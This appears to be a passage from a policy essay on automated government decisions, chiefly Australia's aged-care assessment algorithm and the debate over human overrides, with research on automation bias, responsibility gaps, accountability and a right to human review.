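The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on 26 October 2026 that found the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The law did not let assessors replace the algorithm's decisions, and the public could not find out how an assessor's answers led to a result. Unless the department explained more, Anderson said, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written that it was not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. Both can be right, because an expert can follow equations that claimants don't have.

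Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. According to Orange City Life, he added that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them.

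UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying a report in The Guardian, includes a finding that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications their work required. This is awkward for both sides of the dispute, because the department relies on assessors' skill to defend the answers that go into the tool, as do its critics when they ask for an override.

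The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong one, though press reports that he found "unfair outcomes" can easily suggest that it did. His report describes complaints, including one from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten or eleven months. Such a case shows that something can go badly wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

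The department's main defence is consistency. It argues that funding is limited and that a standard method gives the same support to people with similar needs, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Rae adds that automation helped to cut the wait for an assessment from as much as ten months to a median of less than one. The department's case is also stronger if the budget is fixed, because each generous override then makes somebody else wait longer. An assessor who has spent two hours in someone's home will be tempted to raise that person's level and hardly ever to lower it, and nobody at the assessment represents the people still waiting. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* puts their number at more than 106,000 at the end of June.

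However, the algorithm only treats the same answers the same way, and two assessors may record different answers for the same person. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the IAT includes eleven separate tests, each with its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the results are combined. It adds that no studies show how well integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare. A ban on overrides could make the answers less consistent, because an assessor who cannot openly change the level, which would leave a record, may be tempted to alter the answers until the software produces the level she wants.

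The department also defended its testing, citing the 2023 trial and the assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. On 6 October, less than three weeks before his report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

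The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations was a law allowing assessment delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reports that the government accepted six of the ten but not that one. Rae said the department had accepted the others at least in principle. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

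### What the July concession changed

By the time the report appeared, the government had already promised some human intervention, but press accounts differed on how much. Brown began an article of 2 July 2026 by saying that humans would be allowed to overrule the tool. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed the introduction of "human oversight" of both funding levels and priority. Liao wrote that the promised intervention was not a full human override.

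Under the plan Rae described in an interview that day, the assessor would collect the information and the algorithm would apply the Rules as before. If the assessment delegate agreed with the answers but thought the result did not meet the person's needs, the delegate could not overrule the algorithm but could escalate the case to the department's Secretary, who would have discretion to decide differently. Older people and their families could not start this process, though they would keep the existing right to a review.

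Parliament legislated for the escalation route in October, and it is due to start on 11 January 2027. According to The Weekly Times, an official acting for the department can accept an assessor's advice that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions, and another, "clinically informed" approach can then be used. Rae said escalation and override were "importantly different", but maintained that his approach was consistent with the Ombudsman's.

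The Ombudsman's proposal and the escalation route could produce different results for many people. Suppose a woman has one common illness that the tool can easily assess, but her level pays for three visits a week and her assessor is sure she needs five. Under the Ombudsman's proposal, the delegate could raise her level because the result was clinically inappropriate. Under the escalation route, the department might reply that her condition was not complex and leave her level unchanged.

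Escalation has an advantage over letting every delegate decide, because a single office that receives all the difficult cases can see when they share a cause. The government already had to correct one such error in June. The tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help, so the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. But the office that decides escalated cases will belong to the department that designed the tool and pays for the care, so it has reasons to refuse. It could also cause delays. The department's existing review takes 90 days, and Rae said only that he expected escalations to be faster.

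The opposition wanted more, and a bill from its health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to a new assessment. It passed the Senate in July, but the government has the votes to block it in the lower house. Egan (2026) reports in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* that a three-month departmental review announced in June had left out human oversight. In November the Senate committee examining Support at Home made 19 recommendations in an interim report, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment. That recommendation is no surprise, because the committee's chair belongs to the Greens, who had supported the July bill.

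### Disability plans and the power to send a case back

There is a similar dispute over Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support, but it concerns the powers of the tribunal as well as the staff. According to press reports in December 2025, officials would be unable to amend plans that a computer had generated from a needs assessment, and the tribunal that hears appeals could only send a disputed plan back. The agency that runs the scheme replied that a person would approve every plan. This does not contradict the reports, because in aged care, too, a person approves every level but cannot choose a different one.

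The tribunal's powers matter more to the outcome. Suppose the computer sets a budget of A$40,000 a year for a man with a spinal injury, and the tribunal finds that he also needs someone to turn him at night, which costs A$25,000 a year. If the tribunal can substitute its own decision, it can set the budget at A$65,000 and he can hire someone. If it can only remit the case, it must send it back to the agency, which assesses him again. The second budget may be right if the first assessor forgot to record the night-time help. But if the formula gives no weight to that help, the computer will produce A$40,000 again, and he can do little except appeal once more.

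One argument for remittal is that a tribunal that sets budgets one by one may favour people with good lawyers. Another is that its members may know less about disability support than the agency's assessors do. A tribunal could avoid both problems by sending the case back with binding directions, for example that the new budget must cover care at night. This would work only if someone at the agency had the power to depart from the formula.

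The Senate debated a further NDIS bill in August 2026. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported on 17 August that it was likely to pass that week with the opposition Coalition's support. The bill largely kept the cuts in the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. A government counting on such savings has a reason to prefer remittal, because a tribunal that can set budgets itself can exceed the formula. But this motive doesn't establish whether the tribunal may set a participant's budget. That depends on the Act and the rules made under it, and the December reports described only what the government intended at the time.

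### Do overrides improve decisions?

The Ombudsman and the Senate committee both assumed that assessors would use an override well, but that depends on how reliably they can spot the machine's mistakes. Overriding a yes-or-no ruling either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides reduce errors overall only if more than half of them reverse wrong rulings.

Suppose a program gets 90 of every 100 cases right, and an official overrides ten of its results. If she picks them at random, she will on average correct one error and create nine, which raises the number of errors from 10 to 18. If six of the ten results she overrides were wrong, the number falls to 8. To break even, she has to be nine times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one. If the program were right 99% of the time, she would have to be 99 times as likely. An eight-level scale is more complicated, because she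 can also replace one wrong level with another.

The best-known study of real overrides is not encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines American bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. Decisions to jail a defendant are hard to evaluate, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether jailing him was necessary. But cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The study therefore uses the lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if the strict judges had released more people.

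A study by economists found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events, though the economists call this evidence suggestive. Abolishing the override would probably have improved decisions on average, but the court would also have lost its best judges' overrides.

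An earlier study gives more support to human judgement. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline where staff saw a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate a report. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so a badly wrong score could look odd.

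An aged care assessor is probably in a similar position, since she has seen the stairs, the unopened post and the husband who insists he is coping. Her override could add information if the tool has no question about something she has noticed. If she only thinks the formula should give more weight to an answer it already includes, she is replacing a weighting based on thousands of cases with her own, and the bail study gives little reason to expect an improvement.

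### Why officials leave wrong results alone

Officials who have an override may also fail to use it. From 2014 Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a person's group but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The low figure alone does not prove that clerks were too deferential, since an excellent system would also need few corrections. But the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, attributed it to a lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief that the computer was objective. Clerks under such pressure have good reason to leave the result alone. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

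Experiments have tried to isolate automation bias from such pressures, and the earlier results were mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, some with civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. People may still defer too much to algorithms, because they may defer too much to human experts as well.

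More recent experiments have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with a chatbot's recommendations available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. All 44 doctors had been trained to use AI critically, but those given the flawed recommendations scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The experiment was small, and no hospital would knowingly use a chatbot that is wrong in half of its cases. Doctors might also be more careful with a real patient, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

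In *Bias in the Loop*, a larger experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more of the wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The task was much simpler than assessing someone's care needs, but the result is a warning for agencies that make overriding a result more work than agreeing with it. Asking for written reasons can discourage careless overrides, but it discourages justified ones too. An agency could reduce this effect by sometimes asking officials to explain why they had *accepted* a result.

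Reviewers may also lose their skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may have changed. But if the effect is real, an override that works well at first may work less well after ten years, when many officials have never made the decision on their own.

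### What a useful override needs

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise automated decisions. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He proposed that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

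By that standard, neither side in the Australian dispute has enough evidence. The department removed the assessors' override without testing whether the algorithm did better alone, and the opposition's bill would restore it without evidence that assessors can tell whether a level is wrong. Until somebody has tested the algorithm, it still seems safer to let a person intervene when it gives a frail patient an absurd result. But the evidence favours an override with conditions over one that leaves everything to the assessor.

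The first condition is that the official has information the machine lacks. The department could require assessors to name either a fact that the tool's questions don't cover, such as a carer's upcoming hospital stay, or an answer that the tool handles badly. This would exclude overrides based only on sympathy or a general dislike of algorithms. It would also help the department improve the tool, because a fact that appears in hundreds of overrides probably deserves its own question.

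The official also needs enough time to review each case. With five minutes per case, she can check that the form is complete but not whether the level makes sense. An agency that wants real scrutiny could ask her to examine fewer cases thoroughly, such as those where the person is close to a threshold or has a condition that is rare in the data behind the algorithm. She could sign the rest quickly, as long as nobody claims she reviewed them.

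Incentives can lead people to override too rarely or too often. Polish clerks had reason to leave results alone, and Australian assessment organisations that depend on a government contract might do the same if the department treats every override as a problem. A clinician who faces a distressed family has reason to increase the funding. One remedy would be to review a random sample of cases, with and without overrides, and to judge assessors by whether they were right rather than by how often they disagreed with the tool.

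Feedback is probably the hardest condition to meet in aged care. A bail judge could in principle learn which of the defendants she released came back to court. But if an older woman is assigned level 4 and later has a fall, her assessor may never hear of it, and even if he does, he can't tell whether level 5 would have prevented it. Without a measure of correct results, the department can't know which assessors resemble the best 10% of the bail judges, and the assessors can't learn from their mistakes.

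The department could get a partial measure by sending a second assessor to a random sample of people without telling her the first assessor's answers or the algorithm's level. If both clinicians independently chose a higher level than the algorithm, that would be better evidence of an error than one clinician's objection. If they often disagreed with each other, the case for letting either override the algorithm would be weaker. Rae expects about half a million assessments this year, so a 1% sample would require about 5,000 extra visits.

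## Who answers for a verdict nobody can review

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman could recommend an override for aged care assessments but could not make the government introduce one. Whether that counts as accountability depends on the definition. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complains that people use the word for almost anything good about a government, and he defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

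Openness alone does not meet this definition. When the department published information about its classification algorithm, outsiders could study it, but no official had to answer their questions. The definition does allow consequences that are informal or imposed by someone other than the forum. Bovens notes that ombudsmen usually cannot enforce their findings and rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. The Ombudsman's report therefore meets the definition, although it has little force if parliament sides with the minister.

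An appeal also fits the definition. If Ruth Pell had appealed in time, the agency would have had to justify its refusal to a tribunal that could question the agency and replace its decision. Without appeals, other forums could still examine the agency, but most work quite differently.

| Forum | Who can start it | What it examines | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal tribunal | Pell | Her refusal | A new decision |
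| Court hearing a damages claim | Pell, if the law allows it | Whether the agency wronged her, and what she lost | Money, while the refusal stands |
| Ombudsman | The ombudsman, often after complaints | Complaints and the scheme behind them | Recommendations |
| Audit office | The auditor | The program, or a sample of decisions | Recommendations |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Members of parliament | The scheme | Bad publicity, a new law or a resignation |

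Abolishing appeals would take away the only forum in which Pell could make the agency defend its decision to refuse her and get the result changed. The loss would be worst for people refused because of an isolated error. An auditor or a member of parliament might well take an interest if a program wrongly counted tax refunds as wages and refused 6,000 people, but hardly anyone would hold an inquiry into one mistyped wage.

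### The responsibility gap

A forum may also find that nobody deserves blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that this will happen more often as machines learn. Normally the operator of a machine answers for what it does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for defects. The manual gives the operator control by telling her how the machine will behave. With learning machines, he thinks, this arrangement fails:

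1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. So it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for those things.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic, and one leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at great cost to his company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since installation. A machine that learns by trial and error will also make some mistakes however well people build it. Matthias adds that modern societies cannot realistically give up such machines, so they will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

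The first premise is plausible if "responsible" means "to blame". By control, Matthias means that a person knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives, and it seems unfair to blame someone who lacked either. But responsibility overlaps with other concepts, including accountability and liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Many legal systems make an employer pay for an accident that a delivery driver causes, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the difference between blame and liability easy to miss. An agency could owe Pell an explanation, a correction and £360 even if nobody who worked there deserved blame.

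The second premise is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. An agency that trains a model once and then leaves it unchanged can test it on past cases before releasing it. The agency still can't predict every ruling, but it can estimate how often the model errs. Matthias doesn't think statistics help. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he says, that is no guarantee against errors. This is true, but an agency that expects 3% of its refusals to be wrong knows it needs some way to find and correct them, and it has full control over whether to provide one.

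People also decide whether to buy the machine, which cases it handles and whether its rulings are final. They control these decisions even if they cannot predict any of its rulings. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of their dangers. But he calls this a separate issue and replies that there may have been no safer system to choose. That could be true of a rural clinic that has no pathologist and uses a machine to diagnose lung cancer. It is hard to believe of a benefits office, where clerks decided claims before learned models existed. Even an office that needed such a model would not have to make its rulings final.

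If this reply is right, some errors are nobody's fault. Suppose an agency's clerks refuse 5% of valid claims, and it replaces them with a carefully tested model that refuses 1%. Someone the model wrongly refuses may have nobody to blame, since the agency made a sensible choice and the clerks would have wronged more people. If she can appeal, though, the agency still has to explain the refusal and correct it. If the agency abolished appeals to save money, she can fairly blame the people who abolished them for leaving the error uncorrected, though not for the error itself.

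Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that people can extend to new technologies. Tracing an outcome to someone, demanding reasons for it and imposing a penalty are different practices, and one may be possible where another is not. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, also locate the problem in how people think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology. Some philosophers think there is too much responsibility, because so many people contribute to the harm an AI system does. These are good replies to the claim that nobody *ought* to answer for a verdict, but they offer less help to a claimant who knows who ought to answer and has no forum that could compel them to.

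Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate the problem of finding someone to blame from the problem of getting public officials to account for their decisions. They recommend designing systems for "meaningful human control", which means that the systems respond to relevant human reasons and suit the abilities of the people in charge. Australia's aged care system would fail this test when its delegates sign a result they think is wrong and cannot change.

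Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important, and a machine can spare them from having to choose. An official who has one care place and two frail applicants might be relieved to leave the decision to a formula. This benefits the official, and perhaps the applicants too, if the official would have chosen badly under the strain. But the applicant who loses can reasonably ask whether the formula used her correct age, and somebody should have to tell her.

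### Fixed rules and many hands

None of this should matter for the program that refused Pell, which only compares two numbers. Matthias says that when a programmer writes every instruction, the errors are always the programmer's, and people can always find and fix them. Sales notes that government automation is often this simple. Michigan's fraud findings and Robodebt's averages both came from rules that people had written and could have read, yet for years nobody effectively answered for either.

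Matthias imagines a single programmer who understands the machine and can change it. In a large organisation, the person who can read the code may not know the law, and complaints may reach neither the lawyers nor the programmers. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, called this the problem of "many hands", a phrase political scientists already used about government. When many people contribute to a harm, the people who most directly caused it often didn't make the important decisions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains how software adds more hands. Several teams write parts of a program, which may depend on another company's software and can also fail because of the hardware. A learned model involves still more people, including those who chose the data, trained the model and were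 supposed to monitor it.

Governments struggled to establish who was responsible for a decision even before they had computers. Bovens describes decisions that pass through committees and many officials, who have often moved on by the time the faults appear. He calls the result a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

One of the three other obstacles Nissenbaum identified is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. This excuse is more convincing for learned models, because they are bound to make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers could dismiss any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. The excuse is weaker for a fixed rule. If someone enters Pell's income limit as £1,020 instead of £1,200, a colleague can find the mistake by checking it against the regulation.

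Another obstacle is that people blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The last obstacle is that software companies own and profit from their products while using licence terms to avoid liability for them. Matthias has since moved closer to this concern. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This complaint is about power, and it applies to simple programs as much as to neural networks.

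According to Bovens, a forum has four ways to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, which avoids working out who did what. It can start with the person at the top, as parliaments do with ministers. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which he thinks is usually unjust except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what they did. This is the fairest method, but it takes the most work, and a forum that stops investigating too early may blame the wrong person.

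### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. Believing there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on "human error". The operators had made it much worse, but other people had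 designed the control room, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Rules can put someone in this position in advance. Elish cites an American regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, although the flight computers in an Airbus can normally overrule the pilot. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking.

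Operators do not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The accidents happened when a technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands, but the press and the courts concentrated on the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their news coverage, so it cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed. It does suggest that an agency's first explanation of a wrong refusal deserves some suspicion, especially if the explanation is a clerk's typing error.

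### Five people and one refusal

Suppose Pell's agency bought its program from a vendor, and the legislature has abolished appeals at the minister's request. A reviewer inside the agency may check only whether the program correctly compared the recorded wage with the limit. The vendor supplied a safeguard that holds a claim if the wage a clerk types differs by more than 20% from the wage on the claim form. Pell had written £1,045 on her form, so the safeguard would have caught the figure of £1,450, but the agency had switched it off.

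The agency switched off the safeguard to avoid the cost of checking the records it held. The agency processes 50,000 wage records a year, and a trial suggested that the safeguard would hold 3,000 of them, mostly because people's earnings had changed. If each record takes ten minutes to check and staff cost £20 an hour, the checks would cost £10,000 a year. The trial also showed that typing errors wrongly push about 100 people a year over the earnings limit, and that the safeguard would catch 90 of these cases. If each of those 90 people loses a year's allowance of £1,080, switching off the safeguard costs claimants £97,200 a year.

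| Person | What they knew | What they could change | What they can be made to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Clerks make typing errors, and the safeguard catches most of them | The program, if the agency agreed | Meeting the contract, to the agency |
| Head of the agency | The results of the trial | The safeguard | The budget and general performance, to the minister and auditors |
| Data-entry officer | The correct wage, had she looked again | One figure, before the program ran | Her typing, to her supervisor |
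| Reviewer | Pell's payslip says £1,045 | Nothing that affects the result | Following the review procedure, to his supervisor |
| Minister | Some refusals would be wrong, and nobody could appeal | The policy, with the legislature's support where the law must change | The scheme as a whole, to parliament |

The data-entry officer made the most visible mistake and had the least power. The agency can truthfully say that a clerk mistyped Pell's wage, but that explanation alone would be misleading, because anyone who types thousands of figures will get some wrong, and the agency knew roughly how many. The program also gave the officer no way to express a doubt. A computer can process only the kinds of input it is equipped to receive (Blog of the APA, 2023), so a note asking for a check would have had no effect unless someone had built a field for it.

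The reviewer's position is stranger, because he can see that the refusal is wrong but cannot change it. If Pell complains that the reviewer was unhelpful, the reviewer can show that he followed the procedure exactly. He could warn his superiors, and perhaps he should, but they don't have to reply.

The head of the agency is the best candidate for blame. He knew how many people would lose money and had a cheap alternative, so he easily meets Matthias's condition for responsibility. But he answers to the minister and the auditors, who may see only that he saved £10,000. Claimants bore the £97,200 loss, so it does not appear in the agency's accounts.

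The vendor built a safeguard that worked, and it would be harsh to blame the vendor for the agency's choice to turn it off. The vendor might deserve some blame if it knew from other customers what happens when the safeguard is off and didn't tell the agency. Even then, it would have to answer only to the agency.

The minister may never have heard of the safeguard, but when she proposed to make refusals final, she knew that some would be wrong. Members of parliament can question her about that. She can reply that the program treats everyone alike or that very few people complain. The Australian aged care minister made the second argument when he cited the low rate of requests for review.

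All five are accountable to somebody for something, but nobody owes Pell an explanation, a correction or compensation for the refusal. This leaves an accountability gap, even though the program is simple and several people could have prevented the error.

### What winning an appeal leaves unchanged

If appeals were restored and Pell used them, a tribunal would compare her payslip with the record, grant the allowance and tell the agency why. But it would have no reason to ask about the safeguard, since Pell's wage alone settles her case, and the head of the agency would not have to justify switching it off. The next year, typing errors would wrongly exclude about 100 more people. If 40 of them appealed and won, about 60 would still lose their allowance. Australia's tribunal rulings against Robodebt addressed the rule itself, but they too helped only the people who appealed.

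Appeals might even protect the decision to switch off the safeguard. The head of the agency could tell an auditor that anyone wrongly refused can have the refusal corrected, and each successful appeal would support him. Conversely, a parliamentary inquiry might shame the agency into switching the safeguard on without reopening past refusals. Somebody would then have answered for the rule, but Pell would still be £360 poorer.

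An agency therefore needs a way to correct cases and a separate way to question rules. One approach is to make particular officials answerable for particular settings. AUSPUBLAW, an Australian public law blog, describes a book by Yee-Fui Ng that treats managers' internal control of automated systems as central, alongside courts and political oversight. At Pell's agency, a named official could have to approve any change to a safeguard, record its expected cost to claimants as well as to the agency, and explain the decision to an outside auditor each year. The auditor could then ask about the 90 people without waiting for one of them to appeal. Internal controls alone would be weaker, because the head of the agency would be supervising his own decision.

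### Suing over the rule

A lawsuit could address the decision to switch off the safeguard, but Pell's appeal would not. Most recent legal work agrees that an agency cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software. *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (2026), in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, applies national laws to a hypothetical automated refusal. It concludes that under Chinese law, an authority that relies on an algorithm, whether fixed or learned, is still subject to reconsideration and judicial review. The claimant could demand an explanation and ask for the detailed criteria. Those rights would help Pell understand her refusal, but a court that finds a decision unlawful does not necessarily award compensation.

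English law is less settled. The Law Commission, quoted in Local Government Lawyer, is concerned that public law developed to hold human officials to account and that judicial review is not well suited to automated systems. One proposal is to use the law of negligence instead. Courts would recognise that an agency owes a duty of care to the people whose claims it decides automatically, and a claimant would have to show that carelessness had caused her loss. She would sue the agency as a whole, so she would not have to identify a single culprit.

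It is hard to say how far the duty should extend. English judges in the 1970s distinguished policy decisions, which they were reluctant to question, from operational ones, which could be negligent. Setting an income limit of £1,200 is clearly policy, and typing a wage is clearly operational. Switching off the safeguard falls between them, because it was a decision about spending that determined how the program ran. If a court called it policy, Pell could complain only about the typing, and the case would again depend on the clerk's mistake. If the duty covered the design of the system, she could argue that no careful agency would cause losses of £97,200 to save £10,000.

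There are reasonable objections. Taxpayers would pay the damages, while the official who made the decision might keep his job. Agencies afraid of lawsuits might also add checks that delay everyone's payments. And English courts are generally cautious about awarding damages in negligence for purely financial losses like Pell's.

Still, the threat of having to pay has sometimes worked when other scrutiny failed, as with Robodebt, but that case involved hundreds of thousands of people and a great deal of money. The agency took £360 from Pell, far less than a lawsuit would cost. She could try to sue together with the other 89 people the safeguard would have protected that year, but she has no way of knowing who they are or that the safeguard exists.

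## Whether people are owed a human reviewer

Ruth Pell's £360 is too little to justify a lawsuit, and an auditor might never look at her case. Many lawyers and legislators would give people in her position a right to have a human being involved. That could mean any of three rights:

- A *right to a human decision*: an official, not a program, must rule on Pell's claim in the first place.
- A *right to human review*: the program may refuse her, but an official must look at the case again if she asks.
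- A *right to contest*: she may dispute the refusal before any competent reviewer, human or machine, that considers her evidence and can change the result.

A government can respect one of these rights and neglect another. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would read each draft and sign or revise it, and the department would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the tool. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, so a referee working a seven-and-a-half-hour day could issue 90 rulings instead of two or three. Every claimant would formally get a human decision because a referee would sign it, but a referee probably could not decide 90 disputes properly in a day.

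"Human decision" is also hard to define because people shape every automated ruling by choosing the data, the outcome to predict and the threshold for refusal. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has a distinct meaning only if it requires human judgement after a machine has classified a particular person. On that reading, a right to a human decision differs little from a right to human review.

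### The case for a human decision

Some rulings require moral judgement, which is one reason to want a human from the start. An official who decides whether a mother has neglected her child has to consider what anyone could reasonably expect of an exhausted parent with little money. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deciding about human beings involves special emotional and moral considerations, which are missing from the argument that machines should replace people because people decide so badly.

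Huq accepts part of this. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, questions about causes, and cases with too little past data. But he sees these as limits of the technology, not as grounds for a right. He is mainly concerned with high-volume government decisions that depend on predictions or routine facts, such as bail and welfare claims.

For those decisions, he argues, a right to a human could make people worse off. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgement, which found far fewer for the same effort. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. The evidence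 on human overrides is more mixed, but it gives little reason to expect officials to be more accurate in general.

Huq also considers the argument that a government owes people reasons and that a machine can't supply them. He replies that officials often act without giving reasons, as the U.S. Supreme Court normally does when it refuses to hear a case. This reply is weak for welfare decisions, because in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the same court required officials to state their reasons for ending someone's benefits. He makes a better point when he argues that an official's thinking may be as opaque as a learned model, so a human decision does not guarantee an explanation.

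American courts have taken a few steps towards such a right. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. A judge therefore has to make that decision, though she may see the score first.

### Catherine Taylor and the case for human review

Human review is easier to defend because it leaves the machine to handle the ordinary cases. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. Nobody noticed the error until one conscientious official looked into it.

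Huq takes the story seriously but gives several reasons not to build a right on it. One is that a reviewer who corrects some errors will also create new ones. His main example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow them. Sentences then depended much more on the judge, and one study found that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could get a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq admits that differences between judges do not by themselves prove a system flawed, since the rigid guidelines may have had faults too.

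He also doubts that the right people would ask for review. He imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the machine correctly refused but who appeal anyway, and suggests that wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. The reviewer would then hear true and false stories with no easy way to tell them apart. This danger is real, but an agency can reduce it by giving reasons for each refusal.

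Huq next argues that a reviewer often has nothing to consider. Under a standard such as "drive reasonably", a driver can point to many relevant circumstances. Under a limit of 50 miles per hour, only her speed matters, so unexpected facts are irrelevant. But a fixed rule can still be applied to incorrect inputs. Pell, for example, would dispute only the wage on her record, not the rule.

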